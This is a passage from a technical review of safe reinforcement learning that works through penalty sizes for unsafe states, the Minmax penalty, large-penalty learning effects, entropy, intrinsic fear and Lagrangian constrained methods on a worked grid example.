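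This reasoning fails if the slip probabilities can be arbitrarily small. An infinite board could have copies of the slippery crossing with slip probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Each crossing saves four moves, but each needs a penalty roughly ten times as large as the previous one, so no finite penalty would keep the agent off all of them.

Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to random moves when the agent can avoid failure regardless of the disturbances. The infinite board shows that this extension needs a further condition. They expect penalties to harm performance on the constrained task if some risk is unavoidable. They also show that their result doesn't hold for budgets above zero, where a fixed penalty can leave some optimal policies unsafe.

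In a table, lowering the value of an unviable state leaves the values of its viable neighbours unchanged, but a neural network shares parameters across states, so a large penalty can distort the values of both. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for neural networks.

### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) allow random moves from the beginning. Their tasks have no discount, and every unsafe state ends the episode. They call a policy safe if, from every cell, it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. This definition still makes sense when no policy can rule out failure.

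They consider only proper policies, meaning those that are certain to end the episode eventually. Their penalty depends on the range of rewards and two properties of the environment:

- The **diameter** $D$ is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting cells and proper policies.
- The **controllability** $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, one finds the cell where their probabilities of ending safely differ most. The controllability is the smallest of these differences over all pairs:

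$$C = \min_{\pi_1 \neq \pi_2}\; \max_s\; \big|\,P_s^{\pi_1}(\text{safe end}) - P_s^{\pi_2}(\text{safe end})\,\big|$$

(This $C$ has nothing to do with the charge per step in the bound of Thomas and colleagues.) The Minmax penalty is then

$$\bar R = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

This number replaces the whole reward for entering an unsafe state, rather than being subtracted from it. On the example grid, where a fall earns −1 − P, it corresponds to $P = -\bar R - 1$.

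The 2023 theorem has two parts:

1. If the reward for entering an unsafe state is below $\bar R$, every optimal policy is safe.
2. If that reward is above $\bar R$, every optimal policy is unsafe.

The proof of the first part compares a safe policy with an unsafe one that is assumed to be optimal. At some cell, the safe policy's probability of failing is lower by at least $C$, so its expected penalty is smaller by at least $C$ times the full penalty. This reduction is more than $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$, the most that the unsafe policy can gain in other rewards. The safe policy therefore has a higher return, which contradicts the assumption that the unsafe one is optimal.

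### Is every smaller penalty unsafe?

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a chain of four states. From the start, one action leads to an intermediate state with probability $1-p$ and to the unsafe state with probability $p$. The other action reverses these probabilities. From the intermediate state, the agent reaches the goal with probability $1-p$ and otherwise stays where it is. Each ordinary move gives a reward of $-1$.

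With $p = 0$, the agent can reach the unsafe state in one move and the goal in two. If the penalty for the unsafe state is no larger than the penalty for an ordinary move, the agent enters the unsafe state. It heads for the goal once the unsafe-state penalty exceeds 2, which is the Minmax penalty.

The match disappears when the moves become random. For $p$ below 0.5, comparing the expected returns of the two actions gives the smallest sufficient penalty:

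$$\frac{1}{1-2p}\left(2 - 2p - \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The diameter is 2 in all these cases and the controllability is $1-2p$, which gives the following sizes:

| $p$ | Controllability | Minmax penalty | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.67 |

At $p = 0.25$, a penalty of 3 is enough to make the agent choose the safer action, which contradicts the second part of the theorem. The claim is also false when read as a statement about the worst possible task, because no set of ordinary rewards between −1 and 0 requires a penalty above 2.83 on this chain.

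One of the original experiments supports the same conclusion. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried a smaller penalty that leaves out the diameter and found that it still led to safe policies when $p$ was close to 0.5. They call this perhaps unexpected, but it contradicts the second part of their theorem. The proof of that part is wrong because it replaces a term that can't be positive, on the smaller side of an inequality, with the positive amount $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$, and nothing justifies this increase.

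### When two policies are equally safe

A separate problem is that the formula for controllability divides by zero when two different policies are equally safe from every cell, because the smallest difference is then 0. The theorem excludes this case, but it is very common. For example, in an open room with one goal and a pit in the corner, walking right and then up is as safe as walking up and then right.

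The example grid is another such case. One policy follows the long route and steps back from the slippery cell. From row 1, column 3, it can go right to the goal or left all the way round the board. Neither version risks the pit, so they are equally safe from every cell and the controllability is 0.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that deterministic tasks have a controllability of 1. Under the definition, this is true only if no two policies are equally safe. Even their chain has equally safe policies, because both actions do the same thing in the intermediate state. They get the right values for the chain by leaving those policies out.

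One can generalise this by counting only pairs of policies that differ in safety somewhere. Deterministic tasks then do have a controllability of 1, and the argument for the first part of the theorem still works. With this change, the example grid has the following values:

- The controllability is 0.1, the difference between crossing once and never crossing.
- The diameter is 27. The slowest proper policy starts in row 2, column 5 and walks away from the goal to the slippery cell in 8 moves. It then crosses and steps back repeatedly until it falls, which takes another 19 moves on average.
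- The rewards range from −1 to 9.

The Minmax penalty is therefore −10 × 27/0.1 = −2,700, or P = 2,699. This is about 50 times as large as necessary, since any P above 52 keeps the agent out of the pit from every cell. For episodes that begin at the start cell, any P above 32 is enough.

A later poster version of *ROSARL* by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues replaces the exact formula with lower and upper bounds based on the diameter and controllability. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that works regardless of the task rewards. Estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem. The poster version corrects the claim that the formula gives the exact threshold, but its bounds still rely on controllability.

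The abstract of the journal version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), presents only an algorithm that learns the penalty. It does not mention an exact threshold or controllability.

### Learning the penalty from value estimates

The algorithm needs neither the diameter nor the controllability. A policy that earned the lowest reward for the longest possible time would have a return of $D R_{\min}$, and one that earned the highest reward for as long would have $D R_{\max}$. The algorithm uses its lowest and highest value estimates in place of these two numbers. At each step, it does the following:

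1. It updates the lowest and highest rewards so far.
2. It updates the lowest and highest value estimates so far, $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, which also take the extreme rewards into account.
3. It sets the penalty to $\min(R_{\min},\, V_{\min} - V_{\max})$.
4. If the next state is unsafe, it replaces the reward with this penalty.
5. It updates the policy and the value estimates as usual.

All four extremes start at 0. The penalty can only become more severe, because the algorithm replaces an extreme only with a more extreme value. The designer has no new setting to choose but still has to specify which states are unsafe.

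The algorithm leaves out the division by controllability, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting penalty is large enough when moves are random. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect repeated failures to make up for this. Each failure can lower the value estimates, which widens the gap and increases the next penalty.

This may not be enough on the example grid. If the value estimates are accurate, no cell is worth less than −1, so the step reward sets $V_{\min}$ to −1, and $V_{\max}$ is 9. The penalty is then −10, or P = 9. This is well below the switching penalty of 32, so the agent still takes the short route. For it to choose the long route from the start, some value estimate would have to fall below −24 during learning.

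### The lava grid

The first experiment uses a grid with one lava cell, one goal and a wall in the way. The agent loses 0.1 per step and gains 1 at the goal. With probability 0.25, a random action replaces the one it chose. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained Q-learning agents for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs.

The researchers compared the learned penalty with fixed rewards between −5 and 0 for entering the lava. Small penalties led to unsafe policies whose episodes ended early, and large ones made learning take longer. The learned penalty fell between these extremes and gave what they call a good balance between failure rate and learning time. The result doesn't show that the learned penalty was the smallest safe one.

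They then varied the slip probability between 0, 0.25 and 0.5. As it rose, the learned penalty grew and the agents learned longer, safer routes. Failures also became more common, which was unavoidable because the agent starts next to the lava. The penalties remained small, at roughly 1.25 to 2.75 on a task where the goal is worth 1.

### Safety Gym

Safety Gym is a set of simulated robot tasks with continuous movement. In the main test, a robot drives to a goal that moves each time the robot reaches it, while obstacles stay in place. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the task so that any collision ends the episode with a reward of −1.

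The experiments tested the learned penalty with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The comparison methods were plain TRPO and two constrained methods with a budget of zero: constrained policy optimisation, and TRPO with a learned multiplier. Each method ran with 10 random seeds.

The learned penalty led to far fewer collisions than the other three methods. Its returns were lower, partly because the robot also earns reward for moving towards the goal and the other methods took faster, riskier paths. The constrained methods had fairly high failure rates despite their zero budget. They did not find a policy that met the constraint, so the comparison is better evidence about these algorithms than about constraints in general.

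In a second task, a robot had to get around a single large obstacle. Raising the probability of random actions from 0 to 0.25 or 0.5 made little difference to its failure rate over five seeds. This layout is simple enough that the robot can stay well away from the obstacle.

The method worked less well on the original version of the main task, where the episode continues after the robot drives into a hazard. The penalty applies at every step inside the hazard, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The robot was still safer than with the other methods, which this time had a budget of 25, but it had trouble earning reward. The learned penalty is designed for harms that end the episode and are all equally serious. For less serious harms, Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest scaling the penalty down, which gives up the guarantee.

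### What the designer needs to know

| | Thomas and colleagues | Massiani and colleagues | Nangue Tasse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | deterministic | deterministic | may be random |
| Discount | below 1 | below 1 | none |
| Needed for the formula | reward range, time from mistake to failure | the same time, rewards in viable and unviable states, worst safe value | reward range, diameter, controllability |
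| What a sufficient penalty ensures | no avoidable failure | no avoidable failure, and the best return among safe policies | lowest possible failure probability |
| Main limits | slips, inaccurate models | slips, budgets above zero, neural networks | unsafe states that don't end the episode, equally safe policies |

Thomas and colleagues' bound is the easiest to use because the designer can often estimate how quickly a mistake leads to failure. Massiani and colleagues' formula can give a smaller penalty if the designer also knows that no viable state has a very low value. Computing the diameter and controllability requires comparing all proper policies, and a designer who can do that on a small grid could calculate the switching penalty directly.

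If the designer knows which states are viable, a penalty may be unnecessary. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues use a filter that replaces a move only if it could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. They prove that an agent trained with this filter never fails, even during learning, and can approach the best return of any policy that never fails. Their proof covers random moves. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, they observed no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

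On the example grid, this filter would block the same four moves as the ViGIS filter with a tolerance and threshold of zero, so the agent would learn the long route without ever falling. To build it, the designer would need to know that a slip is possible but not how likely it is. If every route carried some risk, no such filter would exist, and the designer could only try to make failure as unlikely as possible.

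## What large penalties do to learning

On the example grid, any penalty above 32 makes the long route the best one from the start cell, and raising the penalty further doesn't change that route's value of 2. But a learner must estimate these values from episodes, and the size of the penalty affects how fast its estimates improve and whether it ever finds the best route.

### One fall at two penalties

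Suppose a Q-learning agent has crossed the slippery cell many times without falling. It knows that the next cell is worth 8, so its entry for the crossing is −1 + 8 = 7. Then it slips. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry becomes:

- P = 33: 7 + 0.1 × (−34 − 7) = **2.9**
- P = 10,000: 7 + 0.1 × (−10,001 − 7) = **−993.8**

Both results match the correct average, 6.2 − 0.1P, because the learning rate here happens to equal the slip probability. Ten safe crossings in a row then raise the entry above that average, to 5.6 at P = 33 but only to −342 at P = 10,000. If the agent keeps crossing, the entry fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 2.8 at P = 33 and 690 at P = 10,000.

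The gap between the two routes' expected returns also grows with the penalty, from 0.1 at P = 33 to almost 997 at P = 10,000, so these swings don't make it harder to choose between the routes. A penalty barely above the threshold is enough in theory but hard to learn from. An agent that judged the short route by averaging the returns of whole episodes would need about 15,000 episodes at P = 33 before the standard error was as small as the gap, and about 9 at P = 10,000.

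The larger penalty harms learning when it adds noise to the updates for moves unrelated to the pit. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of moves directly. In their simplest form, they multiply the update for every move in an episode by the return of the whole episode, so the penalty for one fall also affects the updates for harmless moves.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, analyse this problem for self-driving cars. In their model, an accident has probability $p$ and a return of $-r$, while any other trip returns between −1 and 1. As with the switching penalty, rarer accidents need a larger $r$, which here has to be well above $1/p$. The variance of the return is then roughly

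$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \approx p\,r^2$$

With an accident probability of $p = 10^{-9}$ per trip and a penalty of $r = 10^{10}$, accidents lower the return by 10 points per trip on average, but the variance of the return is about $10^{11}$. Estimating the average return to within a standard error of 1 would take about a hundred billion trips. The first accident also takes about $1/p$ trips to occur, however large the penalty is.

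The usual remedy for noisy gradients is to subtract a baseline from the return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because estimating the baseline would be just as difficult, so they take safety out of the learning problem. The learned part of their system chooses a speed, a lane position and which cars to give way to, and a planner that doesn't learn turns those choices into a path that obeys hard constraints.

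### Fitting the drop with a network

A large penalty can also distort the other values that a neural network learns. The network usually learns by minimising the squared error of its Q-values, so the largest values have most of the influence. At P = 10,000, a move straight into the pit is worth −10,001, and missing that value by 1% adds about 10,000 to the sum of squares, as much as 10,000 entries each wrong by 1 point. At P = 33, the same 1% miss adds about 0.1.

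Near the goal, the values of a good move and a bad one differ by only 1 point. From the last cell before the goal, moving right is worth 9 and bumping into the wall is worth 8. A network with limited capacity or training time can reduce its loss more by fitting the drop in value at the pit than by ranking these two moves correctly.

This follows from how the loss works, but there is little direct evidence for it. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) warn in *Viability of Future Actions* that a very high penalty may cause numerical instability when a learner approximates its values, but they don't test this.

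### Accidents before the first success

A large penalty can also stop learning early on. Suppose a wall closes the top row of the example grid, so that the slippery cell is the only way to the goal. The slip probability is now 1 in 1,000, the discount factor is 0.9 and P = 1,000. Crossing is the right choice, with a value of about 4.4. But if the agent slips on its first attempt, the entry for crossing drops from 0 to −100.1. Bumping into a wall forever gives a total discounted reward of −10, so the agent prefers to do that.

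Bringing the entry back above −10 would take 19 safe crossings, and the agent now crosses only when it moves at random. With a penalty of 10, the same accident would have lowered the entry to −1.1, and the agent would soon have tried crossing again.

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that, in an ablation on two simulated tasks, the agent often failed to learn the task at all when the safety penalty had a weight of 10. With weights of 0 and 0.1, it learned but had high costs and many violations. On the lava grid, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties lengthened training.

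One way around this is to teach the task first and add the penalty later. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses agents with penalties of 1 and 1,000 as baselines. For the quadrotor task, these agents started from a policy that had already learned to follow the flight path without a penalty, to avoid poor exploration early in training. Ni and colleagues also train in stages, adding the safety constraint after the agents can finish the task.

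### Cliff walking

Exploration also affects the values the agent learns. The standard example is cliff walking, a grid from Sutton and Barto's textbook. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, and the cells between them are a cliff. UBC's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021) uses the usual rewards of −1 for each move and −100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends the agent back to the start. The agent is ε-greedy, meaning it makes a random move with probability ε, here 0.1, and otherwise takes the move with the highest estimated value.

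Q-learning learns the path along the edge, which is the shortest path and is safe for an agent that makes no random moves. The Q-learning update estimates values for such an agent, because it uses the value of the best next move even when the agent then makes a different one.

SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the move $a'$ that the agent actually makes next. Its update differs from Q-learning's only in the target, which becomes

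$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

SARSA's Q-values include the penalties from the agent's own exploratory slips. An ε-greedy agent next to the cliff steps off by accident on one move in 40, losing an average of 2.5 points per cell, not counting the lost progress. Walking one row higher adds only two moves to the trip. SARSA therefore learns a longer path away from the edge. Zhong found the same when he reran the comparison in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*.

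The difference lasts only while the agent explores. SARSA's convergence guarantee requires the policy to become greedy eventually (Stone, lecture slides). As ε falls to zero, the accidents disappear from SARSA's targets, and the edge path becomes best for SARSA too.

On the example grid, exploration has the opposite effect. The long route passes two cells next to the pit, so it is no longer free of risk when the agent sometimes moves at random:

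| | No exploration | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability, short route | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Failure probability, long route | 0 | 0.055 |
| Average moves saved by the short route | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Switching penalty | **32** | **50** |

The short route still saves the same number of moves, but it now adds only 0.07 to the failure probability, so the penalty has to be larger. At P = 40, Q-learning settles on the long route, while SARSA with ε fixed at 0.1 settles on the short one. If the designer then turns off exploration, the SARSA agent still falls in one episode in ten, although the long route is now completely safe. A penalty that is enough for one learner may therefore be too small for another, even on the same grid with the same reward.

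### Rewarding randomness

Some algorithms pay the agent to act at random. A common one is soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds the entropy of the policy to the reward:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is 0 when the agent always makes the same move and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 when all four moves are equally likely. A weight α, called the temperature, sets how much entropy counts. Designers mostly use entropy to encourage exploration during training. Massiani and colleagues studied how it affects the best policy when some states are forbidden.

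The experiments used two versions of a small cliff grid with deterministic moves, a discount factor of 0.95 and three cliff cells in the middle of the bottom row. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, loses 1 point per move and has to reach the right-hand column, where the losses stop.

**The fenced cliff** has no moves that lead into the cliff. A cell beside it offers three moves instead of four, which limits its entropy to ln 3 ≈ 1.10. This makes the cell less attractive, which makes moves towards it less attractive, and the effect spreads outwards from the cliff. As the temperature rises, the agent's most likely path shifts away from the cliff and becomes longer. If entropy is the only reward, the agent's most likely moves lead from the start to the top left corner and never reach the target.

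**The unconstrained cliff** lets the agent fall in. It then pays a penalty once and can never leave. The penalty mainly controls how likely the agent is to fall, while the temperature controls how far it stays from the edge. The two settings are not independent, though. For any fixed penalty, a high enough temperature makes the policy unsafe again. (The trapped agent has no more step costs and still collects full entropy, so apart from the penalty, falling in is attractive.)

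Without the entropy term, a finite penalty is enough in deterministic systems, as the 2021 proof in *Safe Value Functions* showed. With it, no finite penalty reproduces the constrained solution exactly. The best policy now chooses moves with the probabilities

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\,q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{\,q(s,b)/\alpha}}$$

where $q$ is the value of a move, including future entropy. An exponential is never zero, so every move keeps some probability, including a move off the cliff. A larger penalty only makes that probability smaller.

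It does so quickly. If a safe move is worth $g$ more than an unsafe one, the agent chooses the unsafe move $e^{-g/\alpha}$ times as often. At α = 1, a gap of 6.9 reduces this to one in a thousand, and each further 2.3 points divide it by ten. At α = 4, the same reductions take four times the gap. Massiani and colleagues prove a general version. To keep the probability of every move that makes failure unavoidable below $\delta$, it is enough that

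$$P > c_1 + \alpha\left(c_2 + c_3 \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where the constants depend on the task. The sufficient penalty grows in proportion to the temperature but only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$.

The trained agent can still be perfectly safe if it always takes its most likely move, a policy known as the mode, instead of choosing at random. With four moves, at least one has a probability of 1/4 or more, so if every unsafe move has a probability below 1/4, the most likely move is safe. A finite penalty is enough to ensure that this agent never falls. By contrast, an agent that samples its moves, with a 0.1% chance of an unsafe move at each step, would make at least one unsafe move in about 10% of 100-step episodes.

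The proof assumes deterministic moves, so it doesn't cover the example grid, where the most likely move can be the slippery crossing itself.

### Robustness to noise after training

Massiani and colleagues then tested whether keeping a distance protects an agent from disturbances it did not encounter in training. They trained SAC agents at ten fixed temperatures, with 25 random seeds each, on two simulated machines. They tested the mode of each policy for 100 episodes while adding random noise to its actions.

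The first task was a pendulum that starts upright. Its reward draws it towards an angle of 40 degrees, where the motor is too weak to hold it, and tipping past 90 degrees ends the episode with a penalty of 90. The second was Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. Massiani and colleagues give its penalty for falling as 500 in the description and 300 in the list of settings. The table shows the average share of episodes without a failure:

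| Temperature | Pendulum, no noise | Pendulum, noise up to 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The noise on the pendulum is large relative to the motor's range of −2 to 2. The pendulum leaned far towards the target angle at low temperatures. At higher temperatures it stayed closer to upright, which earned less reward but left more room for error.

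Hopper's results varied much more between seeds, and its most robust behaviour was not always useful. At high temperatures, some agents hopped forward slowly, while others stood still and collected the reward for staying upright. A temperature of 1.0 did worse than 0.8 on both machines, which suggests that the benefit of raising the temperature has a limit. Still, the pendulum results are strong evidence that entropy and a penalty can together produce a safety margin that the penalty alone doesn't. If robustness matters, Massiani and colleagues advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature during training.

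Unlike the cliff grid, both these tasks end the episode when the agent fails. The agent then loses all the entropy bonus it could have collected later, which acts as an extra penalty that grows with the temperature.

### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes a problem that a larger penalty can't solve. A deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the Q-table with a neural network, trains on a store of recent experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid accidents, new experience gradually pushes the old accidents out of the store. The network then forgets the danger, and the agent has to have another accident to relearn it. A Q-table doesn't have this problem, because the entry for a move doesn't change until the agent tries that move again.

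Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability $F(s)$ that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a given number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the states just before it in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both, so it keeps seeing dangerous states however rare they have become. The Q-learner's target is then

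$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - w\,F(s')$$

with a weight $w$ that rises gradually from 0 to its full value. The agent pays for getting close to danger, even when nothing happens.

As printed, the algorithm subtracts the full $w$ whenever an episode ends. This works for games where every episode ends in death, but in a grid world the designer would have to exempt episodes that end at the goal.

Lipton and colleagues tested the method on five tasks:

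- **Adventure Seeker.** A player on a slope earns more the higher they stand but dies if they go over the edge. The DQN learned a good policy early on and later collapsed into always moving uphill. With intrinsic fear, the agents eventually stopped dying.
- **Cart-Pole.** The agent balances a pole on a cart. A fear radius of 5 gave mixed results, because 5 steps before a fall it is already too late to recover. A radius of 20 worked much better. This is the problem of unviable states again.
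- **Three Atari games.** Rewards rose in all three. Deaths became less frequent in Asteroids but hardly changed in Seaquest, where the agent may have learned to trade lives for points. In Freeway, the DQN scored nothing in the available time, while the fearful agent learned to cross the road.

On the toy problems, Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying the catastrophes more often without a fear model. This didn't improve on the plain DQN, so replaying catastrophes was apparently not enough without also penalising the states near them.

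The fear term isn't potential-based, so it can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues bound the loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $J$ is the average reward per step, and the original best policy $\pi^*$ spends at most a share $z$ of its time in danger states, then the best policy $\tilde\pi$ under fear satisfies

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge J(\pi^*) - w z$$

The bound holds because the fear penalty lowers the original policy's average reward by at most $wz$, and the new policy does at least as well under the changed reward. With the Atari weight of 0.5 and 1% of the time in danger, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With the weight of 40 from Adventure Seeker, the bound is uninformative once $z$ reaches 1/40, because the average reward can't fall by more than 1.

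On a small board, the fear penalty can even favour the riskier route. Suppose $F$ equals 1 for the three cells next to the pit, and the goal is exempt. The long route passes two of these cells and loses $2w$. The short route passes only the slippery cell and loses $w$, plus another $w$ in the one episode in ten that ends in the pit. The switching penalty therefore rises from 32 to $32 + 9w$. A trained fear model could avoid this by scoring the slippery cell higher than the other two, but only if its data reflect how often each cell leads to a fall.

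*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez and Sahin, 2025) applies the idea to environments where deadly states give the agent no informative feedback. A network with an added memory produces a fear signal that discourages the agent from exploring states that end the episode. The agent solved these environments, but changing the threshold at which fear sets in produced a range of avoidance behaviours that Sanchez and Sahin compare to anxiety disorders.

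## Keeping the error signal separate and learning its weight

Suppose the designer of the example grid can tolerate one fall in twenty episodes, a budget of d = 0.05. The best policy within this budget takes the short route half the time and returns 3.6, as the first section showed. A learner can search for this policy by keeping the error signal separate from the reward and adjusting the weight on the error until the agent stays within the budget.

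### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The usual method adds the constraint to the objective with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the multiplier. The combined objective is the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = G(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(F(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here $G$ is the expected return without any penalty and $F$ is the expected error, which equals the failure probability on this grid. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the best policy is the same as under a fixed penalty of $P = \lambda$. What is new is that the learner changes the weight after measuring how often the current policy fails:

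$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta_\lambda\,(F(\pi_k) - d)\big\}$$

The multiplier increases when the expected error exceeds the budget and decreases when the error is below it. It can't go below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for entering unsafe states.

A policy that takes the short route with probability $q$ and otherwise the long one returns $2 + 3.2q$ and fails with probability $0.1q$. Its Lagrangian is

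$$L = 2 + 0.05\lambda + (3.2 - 0.1\lambda)\,q$$

The bracket is positive when $\lambda < 32$, so the best share is $q = 1$ below that value and $q = 0$ above it. At $\lambda = 32$, every share gives 3.6.

Now let the multiplier start at 0 with a step size of 20, and suppose the learner finds the best policy before each update. The short route exceeds the budget by 0.05 and the long route is 0.05 below it, so the multiplier moves by 20 × 0.05 = 1 each time:

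| Update | $\lambda$ before | Best route | $F - d$ | $\lambda$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | short | +0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | short | +0.05 | 2 |
| … | … | short | +0.05 | … |
| 32 | 31 | short | +0.05 | 32 |
| 33 | 32 | tie, say short | +0.05 | 33 |
| 34 | 33 | long | −0.05 | 32 |
| 35 | 32 | tie, say short | +0.05 | 33 |

From update 33 on, the learner alternates between the routes.

### Why the average meets the budget

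Each update raises the multiplier by at least the step size times the excess error. (The floor at zero can only make the new value higher.) Adding up $K$ updates gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big(F(\pi_k) - d\big) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta_\lambda K}$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the average error approaches the budget or ends up below it. In the run above, the average failure probability after 1,000 updates is 0.0516.

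Almost all the excess comes from the start of the run. If the learner collects 100 episodes per update, it falls about 320 times during the first 32 updates, while the budget allows 160 falls. A higher initial multiplier avoids most of these falls, but the designer needs a rough idea of the right penalty in advance.

The bound applies to the average over all policies in the run and barely constrains the last one. If training stops after an update with the short route, the agent fails twice as often as allowed, while one update later it is safe but its return is 2 instead of 3.6. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 32 but doesn't solve this, because the best policy at $\lambda = 31.999$ still takes the short route every time.

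Many learners change their policy gradually instead of switching straight to the best one, but they can still oscillate on this grid. The share of short routes grows while the multiplier is below 32 and shrinks while it is above. The multiplier rises while the share is above one half and falls while it is below. The share is furthest from one half when the multiplier reaches 32, so the multiplier moves past 32 and both keep oscillating around the solution.

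On a small board, the designer can get the intended mixture by saving the policies from the second part of the run and drawing one at random before each episode.

### Why a fixed penalty can't select the mixture

With a fixed penalty of 32, the penalised return is 2 + 3.2q − 32 × 0.1q = 2 for every share $q$. The coin toss is therefore optimal, but so is always taking the short route. At any other penalty, only one of the two routes is optimal.

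Massiani and colleagues make the same point in *Safe Value Functions* with a two-state example. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay and earn nothing or earn 1 point by moving into a failure state. The discount factor is 0.1, and the budget on discounted failure is 0.01. The failure comes one step after the choice, so the discount reduces its weight to a tenth, and the agent may choose the unsafe move with probability $\theta = 0.1$. With a penalty $P$ for failing, the objective becomes

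$$\gamma\,\theta\,(1 - \gamma P)$$

At $P = 10$ the bracket is zero, so all values of $\theta$ are equally good, including certain failure. Below 10, certain failure is best, and above 10, the agent never takes the risk. The critical penalty is 10 for any budget above zero that still limits the agent, so its value carries no information about how much risk the designer would accept. (The formula counts the choice only once. If the agent faces it again at each step, the right share is 1/11 instead of 0.1, but the tie is still at 10.)

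In two grid experiments, the best policy that satisfies the constraint is a random mixture of two routes. In *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the best unconstrained policy on a Mars rover grid always goes up from the start, while the best constrained policy goes left or up with certain probabilities. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares learners on a similar grid. The fixed-weight learner took only one of the two routes, so it either broke the constraint or lost a lot of reward. The constrained learner converged to the optimal mixture. On a larger grid, a learner with a cautious fixed weight avoided violations but lost much more reward.

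A fixed penalty may not find the best deterministic policy either. Suppose the example grid had a third route with a failure probability of 0.05 and a return of 3, making it the best deterministic choice within the budget. This route beats the long route only if the penalty is below 20, since 3 − 0.05P must exceed 2, and beats the short route only if the penalty is above 44, so no fixed penalty selects it. A learned multiplier would also skip this route and switch between the other two, because their mixture fails just as often and returns 3.6.

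### The zero duality gap

These examples seem to conflict with a well-known theorem. For each multiplier, take the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. On the example grid this is

$$D(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 5.2 - 0.05\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \le 32 \\ 2 + 0.05\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \ge 32 \end{cases}$$

The function $D$ falls until $\lambda = 32$ and then rises, so its lowest value is 3.6, which equals the best return within the budget. Finding the lowest value of $D$ is called the dual problem. The duality gap, which is the difference between that value and the best return within the budget, is therefore zero.

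Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this holds generally for discounted problems. They assume bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy every constraint with room to spare. The result isn't obvious, because the return is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities. The proof avoids this difficulty in three steps:

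1. It describes each policy by its occupation measure, a discounted version of the action frequencies in the linear program from the first section. Return and expected error are again linear in these frequencies.
2. Any weighted average of two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable by some policy. Two policies with different errors and returns can therefore be blended, and the blend has the averaged error and the averaged return.
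3. The best return is therefore a concave function of the budget, and under Slater's condition this implies a zero gap.

On the example grid, the best return is $2 + 32d$ for budgets $d$ up to 0.1 and stays at 5.2 after that. The slope is the multiplier, and it measures how much return the designer would gain by loosening the constraint. For example, raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.06 would gain 0.32 points per episode.

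The second step requires stochastic policies. If the agent must be deterministic, the best return within a budget of 0.05 is 2, but the lowest value of $D$ is still 3.6, leaving a gap of 1.6.

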